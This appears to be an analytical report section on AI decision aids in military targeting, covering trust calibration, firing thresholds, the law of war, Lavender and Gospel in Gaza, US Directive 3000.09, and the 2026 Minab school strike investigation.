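The best-supported choice is to let operators practise on the actual aid and promptly show them where it was wrong. The workers in the game could benefit from the AI only because feedback taught them its errors, while Holbrook's participants got no feedback and kept trusting random advice. A typical set of practice tracks contains too few errors to teach this well. If the aid is right 95% of the time, 40 tracks will contain two errors on average, and about one operator in eight will see none. Trainers should include extra errors, chosen from the aid's test results, and tell operators they have done so. After an update, practice should concentrate on tracks that the old and new versions treat differently.

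Making operators commit to a judgement before they see the aid's is useful, but it doesn't reliably prevent overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Neither measure suits an alarm about an incoming missile, which has to appear at once. Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, yet most still gave way to it. The stronger reason for asking first is that the staff can then measure reliance.

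The evidence favours displays that make the aid's answer easy to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This supports showing several probabilities, with the two or three most important reports and a link to the original of each, rather than a page of generated reasoning. A human-like voice seems to make the aid somewhat more influential without adding any evidence. In Holbrook's online experiment, participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that showed its answer in a text box. The difference is small, so a plain text box gives little protection against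 undue influence.

None of these experiments compared the three displays using experienced officers, so a headquarters choosing between them should run its own trial on recorded tracks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like 8.3% versus 18.2%, it would need about 180 judgements per display in which the advice is wrong. With 20 operators, each would have to judge nine such tracks per display, and somewhat more if some operators are consistently more trusting than others.

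## Deciding on the assessment and keeping human judgement effective

Suppose an operator reads the display correctly and tells the commander that an aircraft on it has a 76% probability of being hostile. The two countries are at war and a missile battery is in range. The commander still cannot decide whether to fire from that probability alone, because the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, what else the staff could do, and the law.

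### When a probability is high enough to act on

Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong attack and *M* the cost of missing a real attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Firing is the cheaper choice only when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the commander considers attacking a non-hostile aircraft 20 times as bad as failing to attack a hostile one, firing is justified only when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 20/21, or about 0.95. At a probability of 0.76, the expected harm is 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 from firing and 0.76 from holding fire, so the commander should hold fire even though the aircraft is probably hostile.

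In the earlier example of double counting, a ship's relayed copy of a radar report raised the probability for the same track to 0.96. Firing then seems to have an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, compared with 0.96 for holding, so the copied message alone has reversed the decision in favour of firing.

The ratio of 20 is a value judgement that nobody can measure, so the commander should set it, not the developer who chooses the colour bands on the screen. A ratio of 10 puts the threshold at 0.91, and a ratio of 100 puts it at 0.99. The formula also assumes that the model is well calibrated at the top of its range, where there are usually few cases to check. A staff needs about 60 correct assessments in a row in that range before it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of them are wrong.

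There are usually other options besides firing and holding, such as sending a fighter close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. At a probability of 0.76, the best immediate choice is to hold, with an expected loss of 0.76, so a perfect identification is worth any delay that adds a smaller loss than that. At 0.97, the best immediate choice is to fire, with an expected loss of 0.6, and a perfect identification would still be worth up to 0.6, so further checking can be worthwhile even after the probability passes the threshold for firing.

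The formula also treats each target separately. If 1,000 targets each have a well-calibrated probability of 0.96, the formula would allow all 1,000 attacks, and the staff should expect about 40 of them to be wrong.

### What the law asks that the formula leaves out

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party to it but accepts the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding.

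Distinction means that a force may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. Under the formula, enough successful attacks can outweigh a civilian's death, but distinction forbids aiming at civilians whatever the gain. An honest mistake is not automatically a violation, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A wrong attack at 0.96 may therefore be lawful, but a figure of 0.96 is not enough to make it lawful.

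The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If a drone could look at the target within five minutes at little risk, the staff has to send it, even if the probability is far above the threshold. The duty to call off the attack continues after approval, so someone has to keep watching for new reports until it is too late to stop the attack.

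Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a model gives a 0.99 probability that a vehicle beside a block of flats is a missile launcher, the threshold formula approves the attack, because it accounts only for the risk of misidentifying the target and leaves out the people in the flats. Software can help estimate how many people are inside, but it can't determine how many of their deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the launcher.

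Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and there is a similar presumption for places such as schools and houses. The text gives no percentage, but it can hardly mean any doubt at all, since some doubt remains even at a probability of 0.99. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

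A target can be assessed as probably hostile with little evidence about that particular target. If 96% of the aircraft in a sector are hostile, the prior alone exceeds the threshold, and an officer who fires on that basis has verified nothing about the individual aircraft. The same problem arises when software marks a man as a fighter largely because of his age and district. A staff can guard against this by displaying the prior separately and by requiring a minimum weight of evidence about the individual target as well as a high final probability.

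### The dispute over the final decision

Armed forces that use decision aids usually defend them by saying that a person makes the final decision and that better information can reduce harm to civilians. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise these systems in *AI Decision Support Systems*, but their illustration shows how the second claim could be true. In it, a target is about to move, and the only weapon within reach has a larger blast radius than the one first planned. The software flags this change, which a tired staff might have missed, and recalculates the expected harm so that the commander and the legal adviser can weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

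Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems structure the decision before the human becomes involved. In *Transcending weapon systems*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Klaus argued that decision aids could have an even bigger effect than autonomous weapons because they can shape decisions about the use of both weapons and troops. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, write that people concentrate on the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, and that their later judgements stay close to the first answer they see. Someone given a list of targets sees the targets immediately but may have to work hard to find the reasons for rejecting one of them.

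Some shaping is unavoidable, and it does not by itself cause wrongful attacks. If software ranks 10,000 sites and shows reviewers only the top 100, they never see the other 9,900. That may waste missiles on minor targets, but it harms no civilians if the reviewers catch every error among the 100.

How many errors reviewers need to catch depends on how many the software makes. Suppose it nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewers approve all 900 correct ones. If they catch only 10 of the errors, 90 of the 990 approved targets are wrong, or 9%. To meet the commander's threshold of 0.95, meaning that at least 95% of approved targets are correct, they must catch at least 53. A person makes the final decision in both cases, so human approval alone does not ensure that the threshold is met.

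The critics' argument is harder to answer when the software also selects the evidence. Suppose a patrol reports that a warehouse has become a clinic, but the software leaves that report out of its summary. A conscientious reviewer with enough time could read the whole summary and still approve an attack on the building. The final human decision protects the clinic only if the reviewer can search the original reports and has a reason to do so.

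The claim that an aid reduces harm needs its own test, which must separate the rate of errors from their number. Suppose an aid halves the share of wrong attacks from 4% to 2%, while the number of attacks rises from 100 to 1,000 a day. Wrong attacks would rise from 4 to 20 a day, so an army could truthfully report that its error rate had halved even though it was making five times as many mistakes. If the number of attacks had stayed at 100, the aid would have prevented two mistakes a day. A faster campaign might also end sooner, so a full comparison would count harm over the whole war. Article 36, a British campaign group, argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh this. That is a fair reply to promises about future systems, but a rise in attacks alone doesn't show how many of the extra attacks the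 aid caused.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed case is Israel's use of software to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the public detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which rely heavily on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. The 2023 investigation covered Habsora, or Gospel, and the 2024 investigation covered Lavender, which marked individuals as suspected militants.

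Amoroso and colleagues summarise the investigation's main claims. With Gospel, the number of potential targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. One source compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to examine a target in depth, and complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A source on Lavender said that staff often served as a rubber stamp, spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The investigation reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose link to a militant group, or none.

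If that account is correct, the check could catch very few errors, because it would reveal when the software had marked a woman but not when it had marked the wrong man. If 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers would need to catch 55 of them to meet the 20-to-1 standard, and they would probably catch far fewer.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law.

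The two accounts conflict on what the system does, but less directly on how people used it. A directive can require an independent examination, and an officer under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each file was open, what else the analyst consulted and how many nominations analysts rejected would do much to show how people used the system. An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft urged policymakers and the public to press Israel on how human review works in practice in these operations.

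Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice, as described, breaches the duty to take precautions. They add that a force which knowingly accepts a 10% error rate is virtually certain to attack people it is not allowed to target. The first conclusion follows if the sources are right about the 20 seconds. The second also depends on how many errors later checks removed, and on whether the 10% applies to the people attacked or only to those marked. Human Rights Watch (2026) has also documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, and notes that only some use AI.

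### How much time a review leaves

Speed was also a concern in the American campaign in Iran. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could process before Maven. It also quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that forces fired over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours and that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to the work in Maven. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets struck by the United States and Israel together over 40 days.

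Dividing the time available by the number of targets gives the average time a review could have taken if all the reviewing had happened during the operation.

| Published pace | One team working without a break | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 17,000 targets in 40 days | 203 seconds | 68 minutes |

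Reviewing 1,000 targets a day could mean a glance at each one or half an hour's work, depending on the number of review teams, which the published figures don't include. Keeping twenty teams on duty around the clock would require 60 teams working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would also have less time per target during busy periods. If half of the 1,000 targets reached them within four hours, twenty teams would have less than 10 minutes for each.

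Much of the reviewing may also have happened earlier. Planners often study fixed sites such as air bases for months before a war. If they had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets, twenty teams could spend about 2.4 hours on each of the other 200. But old reviews go out of date, as the record for the school site in Minab had, so the teams would also have to check that nothing had changed. At 10 minutes each, checking the 800 would take 133 of the 480 available team-hours, leaving about 1.7 hours for each new target. That is still a reasonable amount of time, but a campaign that ran out of prepared targets would lose this advantage.

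To judge the reviews in Iran, an outsider would need to know the number of teams, the date of each target's last full review, and the time spent on the newest targets. The arithmetic alone can't show that the reviews were poor. Just Security adds that nobody can conclude from the pace alone that AI made it possible. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

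Software can also save time, and the commander decides how to use it. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, including 20 to collect documents, and software cuts the collecting to 2 minutes. The commander could have reviewers use the 18 minutes saved to look for evidence that the target is not valid, or keep judgement at 10 minutes and have them review five targets an hour instead of two. Klaus expects the second outcome, because a fast pace soon becomes the standard and colleagues put pressure on anyone who slows down to check. Amoroso and colleagues call the resulting shortage of time induced rather than inherent, because superiors impose it.

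Nuclear early warning is their example of an inherent shortage. A missile typically reaches its target less than 30 minutes after launch, and faster detection gives leaders longer to think only if checking the alarm doesn't use up the time gained. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner but its output takes five minutes longer to verify, leaders lose two minutes. They also can't safely rely on good test results instead of verifying the alarm. A single false alarm could start a war, and showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials.

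### Making human judgement checkable

Amoroso and colleagues propose a standard for "meaningful human control" of decision aids. The people deciding must be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter the advice. The standard is sensible, but it is hard to check whether someone meets it, since an officer who approves everything could claim to. Just Security found that none of the US Senate bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time and independence it requires.

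A staff can replace the general standard with conditions that leave a record.

| Condition | What the staff can record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Minutes spent on each target, and the length of the queue | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows |
| Independent evidence | Original reports the reviewer opened, and where they came from | Every report leads back to one source |
| Authority to refuse | Refusals, and who overruled them | Nobody refuses, or superiors overrule nearly every refusal |
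| Knowledge of the model's limits | Scores on cases that the current version gets wrong | Officers can't predict where it will fail |
| Measured disagreement | How often reviewers reject flawed and sound test targets | They reject both equally often |

The time condition works best as a limit on output. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, twenty teams can handle 640 targets a day. When the software nominates 1,000, the other 360 should wait so that reviews are not shortened. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to act, and the law requires only feasible precautions. But a limit for planned attacks would stop staff from treating every target as an emergency. Amoroso and colleagues similarly recommend designing systems to slow down the highest-stakes decisions.

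Evidence is independent only if it could have pointed to a different answer from the aid's. A second screen that draws on the same radar feed as the aid adds very little. The reviewer might instead look at a recent image before seeing the aid's label for it, or call a unit that can see the site.

Authority to refuse depends on incentives as well as rank. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the software will take the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas an officer who follows it can blame the software. Suppose an officer expects to lose one point of reputation for approving a target that proves wrong, and three for rejecting one that proves right. By the formula for thresholds, that officer does best by approving every target with a probability of being right above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, even if the commander has announced a threshold of 95%. Judging officers by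 the number of targets they generate, as the source in Israel described, also encourages them to approve doubtful targets. Staffs could reward well-founded refusals, and send disputed ones to someone who isn't responsible for the day's total of targets.

Officers need to know the limits of the model version they are using, since an update can change where it makes errors. Klaus recommends training that builds scepticism, and Amoroso and colleagues warn against training that teaches only how to operate the software. They also cite research on people who accept advice mainly when it confirms what they already believed. A useful exercise would therefore include wrong recommendations that officers are likely to find convincing.

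The rate at which reviewers reject targets shows how well they catch errors only if the staff knows which targets were wrong. Reviewers who reject 2% of targets could be catching every error of a good aid, or a fifth of the errors of an aid that is wrong 10% of the time. Trainers can find out by adding flawed targets to recorded cases. They should not do this in live reviews, where missing a planted target could get someone killed. Suppose reviewers reject 16 of 20 flawed targets. With an aid that is wrong 10% of the time, a team must catch 55% of errors to meet the 20-to-1 standard. A team that caught only that many would reject 16 or more about 2% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the team meets the standard. Trainers should also count how many sound targets the team rejects, since a team that rejects everything would score 20 out of 20.

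Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement. They also want systems to preserve readable traces of their reasoning. These traces may help, but staff should not count them as independent evidence because they are the model's own explanations.

### What US Directive 3000.09 covers and omits

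The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this phrase had carried over from the previous version and was central to the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The directive's glossary doesn't define the phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says that it has lacked a clear definition.

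For the weapons it covers, the directive requires that operators be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and continue after changes. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

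But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. That appears to exclude most software for situation assessment, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways read it as excluding programs that recommend targets. A program that ranks tracks inside a missile launcher is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's rules on interfaces, training and testing apply. The same program on a headquarters computer would probably fall outside those rules, even though it sends the same ranking to the same crew.

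Even for weapons, the directive's definitions depend on a formal human choice. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that "have been selected by an operator", and the directive defines selection as identifying a target for engagement. It sets no minimum time for that choice and does not require evidence from outside the system. Despite their exclusion, decision aids are still subject to other rules, including the law of war and the Pentagon's general testing requirements.

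Both chambers of Congress have considered closing the gap. Section 1524 of the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the directive to such aids. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling the extension to mission planning a "big change".

Section 1647 of the Senate bill would apply to autonomous weapons and to military AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, it would require "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that a commander or operator can supervise or stop the system's use of force, ensure that it is lawful, and understand the context. This requirement suits a weapon better than a decision aid, which does not itself use force. Other parts of the Senate text are closer to what a headquarters needs. They would sort systems into two tiers of risk, require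 records of the data and logic behind target selection, and require training for staff to question and override AI outputs.

Sorting tools by risk would answer the main objection to a broader directive, that it could burden harmless ones. Just Security contrasts image-analysis software whose results an analyst later verifies with systems that help to nominate targets or recommend strikes. The first group needs much lighter rules. But a tool can move from the first group to the second without any change to its code if analysts stop verifying its results. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bills as of 15 October, when the Senate text was still the committee's version.

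### International talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The advocacy group Article 36 urged states to use the convention's review conference, due in November 2026, to move to negotiating a legal instrument. It also asked them to consider AI-led targeting systems separately, because a treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves could exclude decision aids, as the US directive does. Amoroso and colleagues proposed a treaty on military AI that would cover these aids. They doubted governments would agree to one soon, and suggested writing the same principles into national military manuals in the meantime.

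The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover a wider range of military uses but produce only voluntary commitments. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, according to Reuters. The United States and China did not sign. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not address software that recommends targets for conventional attacks.

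## Investigating errors and assigning responsibility

After a mistaken AI-assisted attack, investigators have to establish which people did what, even if the government has affirmed that humans are responsible for such attacks. People's memories of what a screen showed are unreliable, and the developer may have changed the software since the attack. An investigation therefore depends on what the staff recorded at the time.

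### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| The reports used, with their sources and the time of each observation | Whether a warning arrived before the decision, and whether two reports were copies of one |
| The model version, its settings and the database as it stood at the time | Whether the model had a known fault, and whether an overdue update would have changed the answer |
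| The model's exact output | Whether the model was wrong or somebody misread it |
| What the operator's screen showed, and what the operator opened | Whether the operator could have seen a reason for doubt |
| Every change to the reports, the model or the assessment, with its author and time | Whether somebody corrected or altered a record after the attack |
| Who approved the attack, when, and on what material | Who had a duty to check, and how long the check took |

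Suppose a missile battery fires on the air track from the earlier examples and destroys an airliner. The logged probability that the track was hostile was 96%, just above the commander's threshold. Investigators find from the log of reports that one of the two reports of the aircraft outside its lane was the ship's copy of the other, so the probability should have been 76%. Without the log, they couldn't rule out that the two reports were independent and the 96% was a sound estimate. The airliner could then have been one of the 4 in 100 such tracks that turn out to be harmless.

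The model version also matters, because a neighbouring headquarters that had already raised the civil non-reply rate to 0.30 would have got 81% from the same reports, even with the copy included. The attack therefore depended on both a copied message and an overdue update, and correcting either would have prevented it, which nobody could tell from the 96% alone.

Whether the operator was careless depends on what the screen showed. If it showed only a red band for everything above 75%, the operator could not have seen that one report copied the other, and more of the blame falls on whoever designed and accepted the display. If it listed both reports with identical observation times, the operator missed a visible sign of the duplication.

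The log of changes shows investigators what the database contained at the time of an attack. After a mistaken attack, a conscientious analyst will correct the faulty entry at once. Without the log, anyone who opens the database the next day sees the correct entry and may conclude that the officer ignored it.

Replaying a language model is less exact than replaying a Bayesian network, so the staff has to keep the original text. Running the model another 50 times on the same documents still shows whether it left out a warning by chance or does so in most runs.

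Investigators also know how the case ended, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. They can correct for this by mixing the original file with other cases and giving them all to ten officers who don't know the outcomes. If eight of the ten approve the attack, the file was misleading, and replacing the original officer would achieve little. If only one approves it, the investigators have good reason to examine the original officer's conduct.

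### The strike on the school in Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The US military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the nearly finished investigation report would not be released until after the 3 November elections. The investigation report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

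The physical evidence is the strongest part of the public record. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, uses satellite images and press reports to show how the school building changed. The building originally belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, workers fenced it off from the base, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had been visible online for years. Geolocated video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

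Officials have conceded little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* quotes President Trump as saying in the summer, "I don't think it was us," and Defense Secretary Hegseth as saying the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

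The most formal public finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts. In September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that these attacks included the Tomahawk strikes on the school, which the mission called clearly identifiable, and an attack on a sports complex and residential area in Lamard that killed 22 civilians.

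Almost everything known about the internal targeting process comes from anonymous officials. By their account, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to create the coordinates for the strike, without checking it against current images. The label may have gone out of date partly because the DIA was occupied with other work. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the agency, which had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

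One analyst had noted the change in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the information had not spread sufficiently between agencies. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that at least some analysts spotted the walls, entrances and playground but the main targeting database stayed the same. These reports agree, but they are probably not independent, because all three rely on people with knowledge of the same inquiry, who may be the same people.

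The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date.

The approval is the least documented step. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes normal practice. The base would have been on a list that the military had built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at the base again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this, and their description of normal practice is weak evidence of how this strike was approved.

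Of the listed records, the public has part of the evidence and part of its history. It does not know which version of the Maven Smart System was in use that morning, what Maven produced for this site, what the reviewer's screen showed, or who approved the strike. Without the screen record, the public cannot tell whether the screen showed a current image of a playground or only a label reading "naval base". An image of the playground would suggest that the reviewer was careless, while a label alone would suggest that the process was badly designed.

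The timing of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at 10:45, according to Amnesty International (2026), while a teacher who survived put it at about 11:16. Just Security counts three missiles and Airwars (2026) at least two. The teacher recalled less than a minute between the first two missiles, but in another account the principal had time after the first to move children to a prayer room and telephone their parents. The interval matters because the duty to call off an attack continues after approval. If the missiles landed seconds apart, nobody could have seen the first hit and stopped the second. If several minutes passed, the Navy's launch records would show whether anyone had the chance.

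### How many people died

Iranian officials' early figures were higher than later counts that identified the victims by name. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the highest figure, which The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reported in March.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | Not given separately |
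| Prosecutor of Minab county, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Airwars, updated October | At least 157 | 123, all aged 13 or younger |

The later figures deserve more weight. Airwars matched its 157 names against independent sources. The prosecutor's count followed DNA tests, and an Iranian health official had said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which would explain an early overcount. The prosecutor's revision also went against the government's interest. Iranian negotiators had named their team "Minab 168", so an official who lowered the figure to 156 probably had good evidence.

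### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

Semafor's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts for missing subtle changes in satellite images or failing to enter public information about the school into the database. The sources said that in March the military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. The New York Times reported a week earlier that investigators had looked into whether AI or other software was at fault. It added that Claude does not directly create targets.

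Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for software. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings described a chain of failures, which Chennamkulath lists as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

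People could have let the label go out of date, Maven could have recommended the site based on that label, and a person could have approved it after a short look because Maven had recommended it. Just Security raised this possibility in March, writing that AI would not have created the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package". Semafor's sources rebut the claim that AI invented the target, but they don't address whether reliance on Maven made people less likely to notice the mistake.

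Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, since they spoke after most of the investigative work was finished. But both groups may have had motives, since former officials who supported Maven might prefer to blame analysts, and serving officials might prefer to blame software over colleagues. *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes an official confirmation that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign, but the confirmation is about the whole war, not this target specifically.

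The US military can make this kind of error without AI. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But the pace of the first day in Iran suggests AI may have contributed. Before Maven, US forces could process a list only a tenth as long, and a naval base in Minab might not have been on it. It might still have been included, because Trump had made Iran's navy a priority. The records could help resolve this if they showed when the site was added to the first day's list and who or what added it.

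Semafor also argued that AI could have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have found the school. That is plausible, and Central Command seems to agree. According to the Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg, Central Command worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened how it updates planned targets before a strike.

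How much these changes help depends on error rates that nobody has published. If 20 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and the new check flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it will raise 114 flags, of which 16 will be correct, and miss 4 outdated targets. Reviewers who find that six flags in seven are false may start to dismiss them. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so anyone who uses those databases without Maven will still see the wrong entries. Investigators will be able to replay the assessment only if the military preserves a copy of the February version, which is no longer in service.

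### Maven and civilian harm in Somalia

One strike can't show whether AI makes wrong attacks more or less common. In an analysis for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The analysis found that civilian harm from US attacks increased after AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Intercept published the same work as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

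The first finding doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the US military then carried out many more. The second finding is useful for challenging officials who say that AI makes strikes more precise, because they have the data to show this and have not done so.

In a hypothetical case, a military introduces AI and loosens its rules for strikes at the same time. Before the changes, 2 of 20 strikes (10%) kill civilians; afterwards, 9 of 60 (15%) do. If the looser rules alone would have led to 12 such strikes out of 60, AI prevented three. If they would have led to 6, AI caused three. Comparing the periods before and after can't distinguish these possibilities, because the figures are the same in both.

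A stronger study would compare Maven-aided strikes with other strikes carried out in the same months and under the same rules. The military keeps the number of Maven-aided strikes classified, so outsiders can't do such a study. They can't use Iraq and Syria as a comparison either, because the military introduced Maven there in the same month as in Somalia. Even with a full list of Maven-aided strikes, an analyst would have to check whether commanders had used Maven mainly in the harder cases, such as strikes in towns.

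### Who answers for a wrong attack

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of which officer or program made the mistake. The UN mission therefore called on the United States to compensate the victims. Customary law also requires a state to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Just Security notes that the Pentagon's manual and a standing instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff do too. An honest and reasonable mistake may be lawful, so a state's responsibility also depends on what its forces checked before the strike. Just Security concluded that approving a strike on a fixed site without confirming that years-old data was still accurate was a violation in itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

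Criminal liability is harder to establish. Just Security called a war-crimes prosecution unlikely, because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The UN mission reached a seemingly different conclusion, but it applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal court and made a finding about a state, whereas a prosecutor has to prove what an individual knew. Courts also differ on the mental state required, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. In any case, neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

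Just Security describes the test for the commander as knowing of a violation or consciously disregarding clear information about it. That is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. For military commanders, the test in Article 28 is whether they should have known, which is easier to prove. That lower standard would help a prosecutor only if subordinates had committed a crime, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing intent. A commander still answers within the chain of command for the choices that shaped the review, such as how many targets to strike on the first day and how many people to assign to checking them.

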